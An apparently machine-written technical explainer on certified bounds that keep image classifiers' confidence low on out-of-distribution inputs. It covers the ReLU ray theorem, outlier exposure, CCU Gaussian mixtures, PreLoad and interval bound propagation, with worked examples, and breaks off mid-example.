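# Certified guarantees of low confidence on out-of-distribution regions

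## Confidence, outliers and what it means to certify a region

A certified guarantee of low confidence is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives no class a high probability anywhere in a stated region of inputs that belong to none of its classes. A classifier is a function that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of K classes. The list has no entry for "something else", so a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will assign a picture of a house number to one of the ten, often with high probability. In-distribution inputs are those the classifier is meant to sort, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are those that belong to none of its classes. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the probabilities drop on OOD inputs. If they reliably did, a medical or driving system could treat the drop as a signal to call a person or fall back to a safe state.

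### Logits, softmax and confidence

For an input x, the network computes K real numbers, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + \dots + e^{f_K(x)}}$$

The confidence at x is the largest of these probabilities. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% and the confidence is 66.5%. Three equal logits would give one third each, the lowest confidence possible with three classes. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 100 to all three logits does not change them, but multiplying the logits by five, to 10, 5 and 0, raises the confidence to 99.3%.

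The gaps often stay wide on OOD inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

### Why confidence grows along a ray

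A theorem in the same paper suggests that the problem is structural. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each unit is either off, outputting zero, or on, passing z through unchanged. Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, every layer is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so the whole network is one affine map, $f(x) = Vx + a$. A network with N hidden units has at most $2^N$ such patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, and the network is affine on each. Each region is an intersection of half-spaces and is therefore convex.

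As a factor α grows, the points αx trace a ray from the origin through the input x. Because there are finitely many regions and a straight line cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, the ray stays in one region beyond some α. In that region the logit of class k is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the k-th row of V. This is a straight line in α with slope $v_k \cdot x$, so the logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds all the others by a growing margin.

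Suppose the three logits along such a ray are 0.5α, 0.3α + 1 and 1. At α = 1 the second class has the highest probability, 46%. By α = 10 the first class has overtaken it, at 72%, and at α = 50 the first class has a probability of 99.99%. This probability rises only because the input moves further out, although the input becomes no more typical of the first class.

The theorem assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues regard as a very weak condition for a normally trained network. It holds for almost every x, except in the rare directions where two classes tie for the steepest slope. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a fixed constant, only shifts the effect to a larger α. The limit covers ReLU and similar piecewise linear units. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that it does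 not automatically extend to the smooth activations now in common use, though a network they measured with one such activation, GELU, also diverged on both sides of its training range.

The result also holds when only some coordinates grow. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) considers a network that receives a brain scan and a date, where only the date moves away from the training data. The scan then contributes a constant to the first layer, which can be absorbed into the layer's offsets, and the original argument applies to the smaller network that remains. The rows of V must differ in the coordinates that grow, because a network whose output did not depend on the date would not become more confident with time. On synthetic and real data, Hoffmann and Klein observed the limiting behaviour within a few years of the dates in a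 patient's record, so the effect does not need very large distances.

The theorem is harder to apply to images because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues still scaled up images of random noise until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, more than 98% of them still had confidence above 95%.

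Some classifiers have low confidence far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of Gaussians centred on training points, so all logits approach zero and the probabilities approach 1/K, where K is the number of classes, far from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, obtained a comparable guarantee for neural networks by attaching Gaussian mixture densities to them, a method they named CCU.

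### Outlier exposure

The most common remedy changes the training but not the architecture. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) train the network on a large set of OOD images alongside the normal ones. The loss for a normal image is the usual $-\log p_y(x)$, where y is the correct class. The loss for an outlier is the average of $-\log p_k$ over all K classes, with a weight of 0.5 in their vision experiments. That average is smallest when all classes are equally likely. With three classes its minimum is log 3, about 1.10. The probabilities 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% from the example above give 1.41, so training pushes them towards one third each.

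Their outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection from which they removed the CIFAR pictures, and they tested on kinds of outlier absent from training. With the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, the share of normal images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Outlier exposure is still a standard baseline. *AOE* (2026) replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction for each outlier, and lowers the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 by a further 2.4 to 2.5%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), however, reports that the gains from outlier exposure depend on which outliers are used in training, and that it cut accuracy by over 10% on shifted inputs, which belong to the known classes but look different from the training images.

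A separate weakness that matters more here is that training and testing use only individual points, and low confidence at those points doesn't limit what the network outputs between them. Hein and colleagues showed this with a method closely related to outlier exposure, using noise images as the outliers. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 10.0% on fresh noise images, the minimum for ten classes. They then searched around each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, allowing every pixel value to change by up to 0.3. The average rose to 98.5%, although the altered images still looked like noise.

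### Certificates and their regions

A certificate is a proved upper bound u on a classifier's confidence at every point in a region R. If u = 1/K + t, where K is the number of classes, then confidence on R is within t of 1/K, the confidence of a uniform prediction. A certificate with u = 1 is useless because it holds for any classifier, so the size of u matters as much as the existence of the proof.

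Existing guarantees cover two kinds of region. The first is the unbounded set of all inputs beyond some distance from the training data. A weaker version, the asymptotic guarantee, shows only that confidence approaches 1/K in the limit and gives no explicit distance. The second kind of region is a ball, meaning all inputs within a radius r of a given input. A bound far from the data removes the ray problem, but it does not cover a photograph of a chimpanzee given to a classifier of dogs and cats, because such a photograph lies close to the training images. A ball around the photograph covers that case but guarantees nothing outside the ball.

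The meaning of "within r" depends on how distance is measured. In the l2 norm, the distance between two images is the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. In the l-infinity norm, it is the largest change in any single value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Image files store each number as one of 256 levels, so an l-infinity radius of 0.01 lets every value move by up to two levels in either direction. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses this radius for CIFAR-10 and describes the changes as hardly visible.

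With five admissible levels for each of 3,072 values, the l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 contains $5^{3072}$ distinct image files. That number has more than 2,100 digits, so testing could cover only a negligible fraction of the ball. A radius means little without the norm, since an l2 ball of the same radius allows only about six values to change by one level each. To contain the whole l-infinity ball, an l2 ball would need a radius about 55 times larger (the square root of 3,072), or about 0.55.

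### Attacks from below, certificates from above

The quantity of interest is the highest confidence anywhere in the ball. Nobody can compute it exactly in reasonable time for a deep network, so researchers bound it from above and below.

An attack is a search for a high-confidence input inside the ball. The usual procedure, projected gradient descent, works out in which direction confidence rises fastest, takes a small step that way, returns to the nearest point of the ball if the step went outside, and repeats this for perhaps several hundred steps. Any input it reaches belongs to the ball, so the true maximum is at least as high as the confidence there. A certificate starts from the network's weights instead, for instance by interval bound propagation, which carries an upper and a lower limit for every neuron through the layers. It yields a number that the true maximum cannot exceed:

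$$\text{confidence found by attack} \;\le\; \text{true maximum in the ball} \;\le\; \text{certified bound}$$

If an attack finds an input in the region with 48% confidence and the certificate gives an upper bound of 61%, the maximum confidence in the region is between 48% and 61%. Better attacks raise the lower bound, and better proofs reduce the upper bound.

A weak attack makes a classifier look safer than it is, while a loose certificate makes it look less safe. Attacks on OOD inputs can easily be weak by accident. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a whole layer of units can be off around an outlier, which makes the gradient exactly zero and gives the search no direction to follow. A certified upper bound of 90% is not evidence that any input in the ball reaches 90% confidence. For one chimpanzee photograph, their certified CIFAR-10 classifier has an upper bound of 22.7% at radius 0.01,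 which holds against every attack within that radius, including any developed in the future.

### AUC, AAUC and GAUC

Papers in this field use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to summarise how well confidence separates in-distribution from OOD inputs, and seldom report confidence bounds for individual images. The AUC equals the probability that a random in-distribution input has higher confidence than a random OOD input, with ties counting one half.

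Consider three in-distribution inputs with confidences 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD inputs as follows.

| OOD input | Confidence as given | Highest found by attack | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

There are nine pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input. With the original confidences, the in-distribution input has the higher confidence in every pair except the one where it has 0.60 and the OOD input has 0.70, so the AUC is 8/9, or 89%. The adversarial AUC (AAUC) uses the attacked values for the OOD inputs and leaves the in-distribution values unchanged. The in-distribution input is then higher in six pairs, which gives 67%. The guaranteed AUC (GAUC) uses the certified bounds for the OOD inputs instead, and the in-distribution input is higher in four pairs, which gives 44%.

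The worst-case AUC is the AUC if every OOD input moved to the point in its ball where the model is most confident. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, define it formally and note that it must lie between the GAUC and the AAUC, here between 44% and 67%. For a method without certificates, the only available upper bound on confidence is 1, which no in-distribution input can exceed. Its GAUC is therefore 0 however well it resists attacks, which reflects a lack of proof and does not show that the method fails.

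All three scores depend only on ranking. On MNIST, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a digit classifier with outlier exposure and tested it on handwritten letters. It reached a respectable AUC of 92.7%, but its average confidence on the letters was 87.9%. Checking that confidence is low in absolute terms therefore requires looking at the bounds themselves.

### How this differs from certifying a label

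Most work on certified robustness starts from an in-distribution input, say a photograph of a dog, and proves that the predicted class stays "dog" throughout a ball around it. Such a certificate allows the probabilities to change a great deal, for example from 90%, 6% and 4% to 40%, 35% and 25%, as long as "dog" still leads. Around an outlier, the certificate must instead prove that no class ever gets a high probability. The leading class may change from point to point, since no answer is correct. A classifier that output "dog" with full confidence for every input would therefore have perfectly stable labels but fail the OOD test everywhere. A low certified bound also has to be read together with accuracy and AUC, because a classifier that always output 1/K for every class would pass the OOD test everywhere and be useless as a classifier.

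Meinke and colleagues defend guaranteeing robustness for outliers but not for in-distribution images. They argue that an imperceptible change should never make an outlier pass for in-distribution, but a slightly altered dog photograph may have become odd enough to deserve lower confidence. Robust training on in-distribution images is also known to reduce accuracy. Their choice means that an attacker can still alter an ordinary photograph so that the classifier mislabels it or the system rejects it as an outlier.

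## Proofs that confidence falls with distance: Gaussian mixture densities

Confidence can grow along a ray away from the data because softmax probabilities do not reflect how far an input lies from the training images. Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU; Meinke and Hein, ICLR 2020) adds a second model that estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution. As that probability falls, the final output moves closer to uniform.

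### The mixing formula

Suppose every input x comes either from the in-distribution or from an out-distribution. The law of total probability then gives

$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}|x) + p(y|x,\text{out})\,p(\text{out}|x)$$

No class is correct for an outlier, so the model sets $p(y|x,\text{out})$ to 1/K for each of the K classes. Since $p(\text{in}|x)$ and $p(\text{out}|x)$ add up to 1, this leaves

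$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}|x) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 - p(\text{in}|x)\bigr)$$

Here $p(y|x,\text{in})$ is the softmax output of an ordinary classifier. If that classifier has 99% confidence in one of ten classes, but the input has a 20% chance of being in-distribution, the final confidence is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 27.8%.

The classifier's own probability can never exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place gives a bound that holds for every class:

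$$\text{confidence at } x \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,p(\text{in}|x)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the network's weights. With ten classes, confidence stays within 0.01 of uniform wherever $p(\text{in}|x)$ is at most 0.0111, even if the classifier has random weights or was designed by an adversary. A certificate therefore requires controlling only $p(\text{in}|x)$, not the deep network.

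Mixing also leaves the predicted class unchanged, because it multiplies every class probability by the same positive number, $p(\text{in}|x)$, and then adds the same constant to each. For example, when $p(\text{in}|x)$ is 0.1, probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% become 36.7%, 32.5% and 30.9%. If the second model misclassifies an ordinary photograph as an outlier, confidence falls but the predicted class stays the same. The mixture is therefore as accurate as the underlying classifier. On CIFAR-10, CCU's test error was 5.8%, against 5.6% for a normally trained network.

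### Two mixtures of Gaussians

Bayes' rule expresses $p(\text{in}|x)$ through two probability densities, which measure how common inputs like x are in each distribution:

$$p(\text{in}|x) = \frac{p(x|\text{in})}{p(x|\text{in}) + \lambda\,p(x|\text{out})}$$

The prior ratio λ is p(out)/p(in), the expected number of outliers per in-distribution input. Meinke and Hein set it to 1 in their experiments, although they note that it should in principle depend on how harmful an overconfident prediction would be.

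For a guarantee far from the data, the density ratio $p(x|\text{in})/p(x|\text{out})$ must provably shrink there. Modern generative models such as variational autoencoders and normalizing flows describe images much better than simple densities do, but they offer no direct way to control the density far away, and other researchers had already found them assigning high likelihoods to OOD images. CCU therefore uses two Gaussian mixtures, each a sum of bell-shaped bumps:

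$$p(x|\text{in}) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{-d(x,\mu_k)^2/2\sigma_k^2}, \qquad p(x|\text{out}) = \sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-d(x,\nu_l)^2/2\theta_l^2}$$

The centres are $\mu_k$ and $\nu_l$, the widths are $\sigma_k$ and $\theta_l$, and the positive constants $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_l$ make each density integrate to 1. Each mixture has 100 components.

The distance d is not the Euclidean one, which compares images poorly. Meinke and Hein compute the covariance matrix of the training images, after random crops and flips, and use

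$$d(x,x') = \bigl\|C^{-1/2}(x-x')\bigr\|_2$$

where C is that matrix with its smallest eigenvalues raised to at least one millionth of the largest. The eigenvalues are the variances of the training images along different directions in pixel space. A shift along a direction with variance v counts for $1/\sqrt{v}$ times its Euclidean length, so an unusual change is long and a common one short. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. Overall brightness therefore varies a lot between training images and fine speckle varies little, which puts an image of random noise very far from the data even though all its pixel values are valid. This matters because of the difficulty with the ray theorem, where images cannot move away indefinitely within the pixel range. In the CCU metric some of them are already far away.

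To secure the guarantee, every outlier component must also be wider than every in-distribution component. A Gaussian falls off as the exponential of minus the squared distance over twice its squared width, so at a great distance the widest component dominates all the others, whatever their heights and positions. Equal widths would not be enough, because with one component of each kind, the logarithm of the density ratio would be a linear function of x, which grows without limit in half of all directions.

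### Fitting everything at once

A single objective trains the classifier and both mixtures together. For n labelled images $x_i$ and m training outliers $z_j$, it maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_i \log p(y_i|x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_j \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k|z_j) + \frac1n\sum_i \log p(x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_j \log p(z_j)$$

where p(x) is the weighted average of the two densities. This is the likelihood of the labels and the images under the full model, with a label drawn evenly from the K classes for each outlier. If $p(y|x)$ were a plain softmax, the first two sums would amount to outlier exposure. In CCU they contain the mixed probabilities, so they train the densities too. A correctly classified image gains likelihood when $p(\text{in}|x)$ rises, and an outlier gains when it falls.

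The last two sums reward high density on every image, whichever set it came from, so only the first two sums and the initialisation make the mixtures specialise. Meinke and Hein initialise one mixture from a fit to the in-distribution images and the other from 20,000 outliers. They also give the mixtures a much smaller learning rate, 0.00001, because the density terms differ greatly in size from the classification terms. The objective does not keep the outlier components wider, so after every gradient step the training code raises any $\theta_l$ that has fallen below twice the largest $\sigma_k$.

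### A one-dimensional example

Take a single in-distribution component and a single outlier component, both centred at 0, with widths 1 and 2. This is the smallest ratio of widths that the training rule permits. Let there be ten classes and a prior ratio of 1. The narrow Gaussian is twice as high at its peak, so the density ratio at distance x is

$$\frac{p(x|\text{in})}{p(x|\text{out})} = 2\,e^{-x^2/2 + x^2/8} = 2\,e^{-3x^2/8}$$

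| Distance from the centre | Density ratio | p(in\|x) | Bound on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 1.375 | 0.579 | 0.621 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.309 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.104 |

Confidence cannot exceed 70% even at the centre, because outliers are half as dense there as in-distribution inputs. At distance 4, the confidence of the mixed output is at most 10.4%, even if the classifier's logits are so far apart that its own confidence is 99.99%.

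Exchanging the two widths makes the bound on confidence rise with distance instead of fall. At distance 4, the density ratio is then about 202 and the bound is 99.6%, so the method would not certify low confidence far from the data, where it is meant to.

### The distance theorem

Meinke and Hein's main theorem generalizes this example and gives an explicit distance. For any tolerance t, it provides a threshold distance such that confidence is at most 1/K + t at every input farther than that from the nearest training image. The proof uses only the triangle inequality and the solution of a quadratic.

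Write ρ for the density ratio at x. The probability $p(\text{in}|x)$ equals (ρ/λ)/(1 + ρ/λ), which is at most ρ/λ. By the bound on confidence, it is therefore enough to show that

$$\rho \le \frac{K t \lambda}{K-1}$$

The next step simplifies both mixtures. In the numerator of ρ, let μ and σ be the centre and width of the in-distribution component with the smallest ratio of distance to width. Its exponential is the largest, so replacing all the exponentials by this one can only increase the sum. The denominator is at least as large as any one of its terms, so the proof keeps a single outlier component, with centre ν, width θ and constant β. This gives

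$$\rho \le \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k}{\beta}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d(x,\nu)^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

Two distances now compete in the exponent. Let D be the distance from x to μ and s the distance between the two centres. By the triangle inequality d(x, ν) is at most D + s, and after this substitution D is the only quantity in the exponent that depends on x. With $\Delta = \theta^2/\sigma^2 - 1$, the requirement on ρ becomes

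$$\frac{\Delta}{2\theta^2}D^2 - \frac{s}{\theta^2}D - \frac{s^2}{2\theta^2} \;\ge\; L, \qquad L = \log\frac{(K-1)\sum_k\alpha_k}{K t \lambda \beta}$$

The coefficient of D² is positive precisely because θ is larger than σ. A large enough D therefore always satisfies the inequality, however small the tolerance. Solving the quadratic, and using the fact that the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, gives a sufficient value of D. A final use of the triangle inequality replaces the distance to the centre μ by the distance to the nearest training image $x_i$:

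$$d(x,x_i) \;\ge\; d(x_i,\mu) + s\left(\frac{2}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right) + \theta\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\Delta}}$$

This differs from the inequality in Meinke and Hein's preprint, where the last term is $\theta\sqrt{L/\Delta}$, without the factor of 2 under the root. The coefficient of D² is Δ/(2θ²), so dividing L by it gives 2θ²L/Δ. The preprint drops the 2 somewhere between the quadratic and the final line. The prior ratio λ belongs inside the logarithm, as in the appendix with their proof.

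The one-dimensional example shows the error. With a training point at 0 and a tolerance of 0.0045, s = 0, Δ = 3, and L = ln(9 × 2/0.045) = ln 400 = 5.99. The corrected threshold is 2 × √(2 × 5.99/3) = 4.0, which agrees with the table. The preprint's formula gives 2.83. At that distance, a classifier with full confidence in one class still has 18.1% confidence after mixing, which exceeds the stated limit of 10.45%. The error affects only the stated distance. Confidence still tends to 1/K as x moves away, and the bound for balls doesn't use the threshold.

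The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internal structure, so the result also covers ReLU networks. The logits can grow arbitrarily fast because they affect the output only through a probability that is at most 1, and the weight on that probability, $p(\text{in}|x)$, shrinks roughly like the exponential of minus the squared distance.

The formula also suggests why doubling the width is useful. With θ = 2σ, the separation s between the centres is multiplied by 1.24 in the threshold. If θ were only 10% larger than σ, the factor would be 11.7. The guarantee would still hold in the limit, but it might begin so far out that it would not apply to any image with valid pixel values.

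### From a point to a ball

A certificate for a whole ball has to bound the density ratio at all its points together. The triangle inequality again suffices. Within distance r of a given input $x_0$, the distance to the centre $\mu_k$ is never less than $d_k^{\min}$, which is $d(x_0,\mu_k) - r$ or, if that is negative, 0. The distance to the centre $\nu_l$ is never more than $d_l^{\max} = d(x_0,\nu_l) + r$. Meinke and Hein put the shortest possible distances into the in-distribution density and the longest into the outlier density:

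$$b(r) = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{-(d_k^{\min})^2/2\sigma_k^2}}{\sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-(d_l^{\max})^2/2\theta_l^2}}$$

The density ratio cannot exceed b(r) anywhere in the ball, and so

$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\le r} p(y|x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + K\,b(r)/\lambda}{1 + b(r)/\lambda}$$

For the ball of radius 1 around the point 5 in the one-dimensional example, the shortest distance to the shared centre is 4 and the longest is 6. Then b = 2e^(−8 + 4.5) = 0.060, and the bound on confidence is 15.1%. The highest confidence in the ball is actually 10.4%, which the table gives for the nearest point, at 4. The bound is higher because the formula combines the in-distribution density at 4 with the outlier density at 6, and no single input lies at both points.

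How loose the bound is depends on the arrangement of the centres. If the outlier centre were at 10 instead of 0, the point 4 would be both the closest in the ball to the in-distribution centre and the furthest from the outlier centre. The bound of 15.1% would then be exact for a fully confident classifier. Meinke and Hein consider such arrangements unlikely in practice and expect the true maximum to be well below the certified one.

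Since b(r) grows with r, the largest radius that keeps confidence within t of uniform is the one where b(r) = λKt/(K − 1 − Kt), which can be found by bisection. Around the point 5, with a permitted confidence of 11%, this gives a radius of 0.70. Checking every point individually would allow a radius of 1.28.

For each of five image datasets, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and searched for the largest ball around each on which confidence is at most 1.1 times that of a uniform prediction, or 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Such a ball existed for every noise image. The balls are large enough to include images that look quite unlike the noise at the centre, and most other detection methods give high-confidence predictions somewhere in them. None of the balls contained a training or test image.

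A low bound on the confidence for noise is useful for detection only if real images receive higher confidence. On CIFAR-10, 529 of the 10,000 test images had a confidence below 11%. These images would rank below the noise if the noise in every ball reached its certified 11%, so the guaranteed AUC is 94.71%. It is 98.70% for CIFAR-100 and 99.92% for SVHN. On MNIST, no test image had a confidence below 33%. The CIFAR-10 guarantee is still strong, but the task is easy, since a person would not confuse uniform noise with a photograph.

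### Outliers that resemble the training images

A photograph of a chimpanzee has similar colours, textures and smoothness to a classifier's training images of other animals, so a mixture of 100 Gaussians in pixel space can barely distinguish it from a photograph of a dog.

The number of dimensions makes this worse than the one-dimensional table suggests. Keep the same two widths and the shared centre, but give the inputs 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10. Each dimension contributes a factor of 2 to the density ratio at the centre, so that

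$$\log \frac{p(x|\text{in})}{p(x|\text{out})} = 3072\,\log 2 - \tfrac{3}{8}D^2 \approx 2129 - \tfrac{3}{8}D^2$$

Between distances 75 and 76, the ratio falls from about e^20 to about e^(−37), and the bound on confidence falls from 100% (to eight decimal places) to 10% (to more than ten). The bound fell much more gradually in the one-dimensional case. Typical draws from the in-distribution component lie about 55 from the centre and typical draws from the outlier component about 111, so the drop separates the two groups. However, an outlier at distance 70 gets no useful bound.

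Certifying low confidence over a whole ball requires even more distance from the data. Around a point at distance 100, the ball formula can certify 11% confidence up to a radius of 13.5, although confidence does not rise sharply until 24.6 away from that point. Real mixtures have many centres and different widths, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not describe a trained CCU model.

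Meinke, a co-author of CCU, later wrote with colleagues that Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough for complex image tasks, so CCU gives no guarantee for inputs close to the in-distribution. In the doctoral dissertation *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023), Meinke writes that the guarantees apply only to very specific kinds of perturbation and to data that is very easy to distinguish from the in-distribution.

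The densities in CCU fail to keep confidence low around near outliers in practice, so a tighter proof could not guarantee low confidence there. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed this by attacking a CCU model trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers. Its AUC was 93.0% on the unaltered images, but the adversarial AUC fell to 23.3% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.01.

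### Why the certificates fail in the l-infinity norm

Most work on attacks uses l-infinity balls, while CCU certifies balls in its own metric. In pixel space, a CCU ball is an ellipsoid, long in the directions where training images vary a lot and thin in the others. A CCU certificate applies to an l-infinity ball only if the certified ellipsoid contains the whole ball.

Suppose an image has n pixel values and each may change by at most r. The Euclidean length of the change is then at most $\sqrt{n}\,r$. The metric stretches a shift most along the direction of least variance. If $v_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of C, the stretch there is $1/\sqrt{v_{\min}}$, and so

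$$d(x,x') \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{n}{v_{\min}}}\;r$$

A CCU certificate for a ball of this radius also covers the l-infinity ball of radius r. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who made this conversion to compare CCU with their own method, instead write the factor as the square root of n times the largest eigenvalue of C. Their expression would be correct with the largest eigenvalue of the inverse of C, which is $1/v_{\min}$. For example, if two pixels have variances 4 and 0.01 and an input moves by 0.1 along the direction with variance 0.01, the CCU distance is 0.1/√0.01 = 1, but the formula with the largest eigenvalue of C gives an upper bound of only 0.28.

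The correction does not help CCU. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the eigenvalues for CIFAR-10 add up to at most 768, and the square root of the largest is at most 27.7. If the smallest eigenvalue is at its floor, one millionth of the largest, the correct factor $1/\sqrt{v_{\min}}$ is at least 36, so the correct conversion requires an even larger ellipsoid than the wrong one.

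For CIFAR-10 and r = 0.01, $\sqrt{n}\,r$ is 0.554. An ellipsoid that reaches this far in its thinnest direction reaches up to 1,000 times as far in its longest, a length of 554. Two valid images are at most 55.4 apart in Euclidean distance. To include tiny changes in a direction where training images hardly differ, the ellipsoid can therefore extend ten times this maximum distance in the direction where they differ most.

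The ball formula is too loose to be useful at such radii. With one component of each kind, a shared centre and outlier widths twice the in-distribution ones, the exponent in b(r) is negative only when the radius is less than a third of the distance to the centre. Beyond that, the bound is no better than at the centre itself. For MNIST, Bitterwolf and colleagues used r = 0.3, which converts to a radius of at least 30% of the CCU distance between any two valid images, and a much larger share for images that are not at opposite extremes.

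Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CCU's certified bounds on confidence exceeded the highest confidence on the test set even around uniform noise. Its guaranteed AUC was therefore 0.0 for every outlier dataset they tried, whether the in-distribution was MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10. On uniform noise, as they stress, this zero reflects only the mismatch between the two kinds of ball, because their attacks left CCU's adversarial AUC at 100.0% there.

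### An extra class instead of a density

Avoiding overconfidence far from the data does not require a density model. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, object that modelling the distribution of images is harder than classifying them. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class K + 1 for outliers. Let G(x) be the vector of features that the network passes to its last layer. The ordinary logits are linear in G(x), but the extra one uses the square of every feature:

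$$f_{K+1}(x) = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b, \qquad \text{all entries of } w \text{ positive}$$

The extra logit is at least the smallest entry of w times the squared length of G(x), plus a constant, while an ordinary logit is at most a constant times that length, plus another constant. The extra logit therefore exceeds all the others once the features are large enough. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class becomes the prediction along almost every ray, under a mild condition like that of the original ray theorem. Their proof also shows that the probability of every original class tends to 0, whereas CCU's output tends to 1/K for each class.

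For networks in general, they prove the weaker result that no original class has a probability that tends to 1, which still allows a limit of 99%. They also observe that layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the features inside a network, already prevents the problem because it keeps the logits bounded. This has the same weakness, since bounded logits can still differ enough to give very high confidence.

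Neither result gives the distance at which its guarantee takes effect. Suppose two ordinary logits along a ray are 0.5α and 0.3α, and the extra one is 0.01α². The first class has a probability of 87% at α = 10 and 99.5% at α = 30. The extra class catches up only at α = 50, and by α = 60 the probability of the first class is down to 0.25%. Confidence rises almost to certainty before the guarantee takes effect, and the theorem does not limit how far along the ray this can continue. CCU's corrected threshold rules out such high confidence beyond a distance computable from the fitted mixtures.

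PreLoad also gives no confidence bound that holds over a ball of inputs. Its proof concerns scaling an input without limit, so it does not constrain the network's output on a chimpanzee photograph or on slightly altered copies of it. Bayesian and Gaussian-process methods, which can also provide asymptotic guarantees, likewise give no bound for balls. For outliers close to the training data, PreLoad relies on training its extra class with outlier images, much as outlier exposure does.

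## Bounding confidence in a ball around an outlier: interval bound propagation

CCU's certificates depend on two density models that barely separate a photograph of a chimpanzee from one of a dog. A useful certificate for the chimpanzee has to use what the network itself has learned, so it must bound the network's output over a whole ball of inputs. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes such a bound with interval arithmetic. It starts from the range of values each pixel can take in the ball, computes a range for every neuron in the first layer, and repeats the step layer by layer up to the logits. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made the method practical for training classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small input changes. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein adapted it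 to outliers in 2020.

### Limits for every neuron

In the l-infinity ball of radius r around an image x, the i-th pixel value lies between $x_i - r$ and $x_i + r$. Only valid images matter, so this range can be clipped to $[0, 1]$. The vectors l and u contain the lower and upper limits for all pixels.

A layer computes Wx + b and then applies the ReLU. If a neuron has a positive weight on some input, that input contributes most at its upper limit. If the weight is negative, the input contributes most at its lower limit. IBP therefore splits the weight matrix into $W^+$, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and $W^-$, which keeps the negative ones. The new limits before the ReLU are

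$$u' = W^+ u + W^- l + b, \qquad l' = W^+ l + W^- u + b$$

The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives valid limits for its output. These limits become l and u for the next layer.

The same calculation is faster when each range is written as a centre and a half-width. The centres pass through the layer like an ordinary input, and the half-widths are multiplied by |W|, the matrix of absolute weights. IBP therefore takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. For a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for normal training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds for training on attacked images, and two minutes for an earlier certified method with tighter bounds.

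### An example with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

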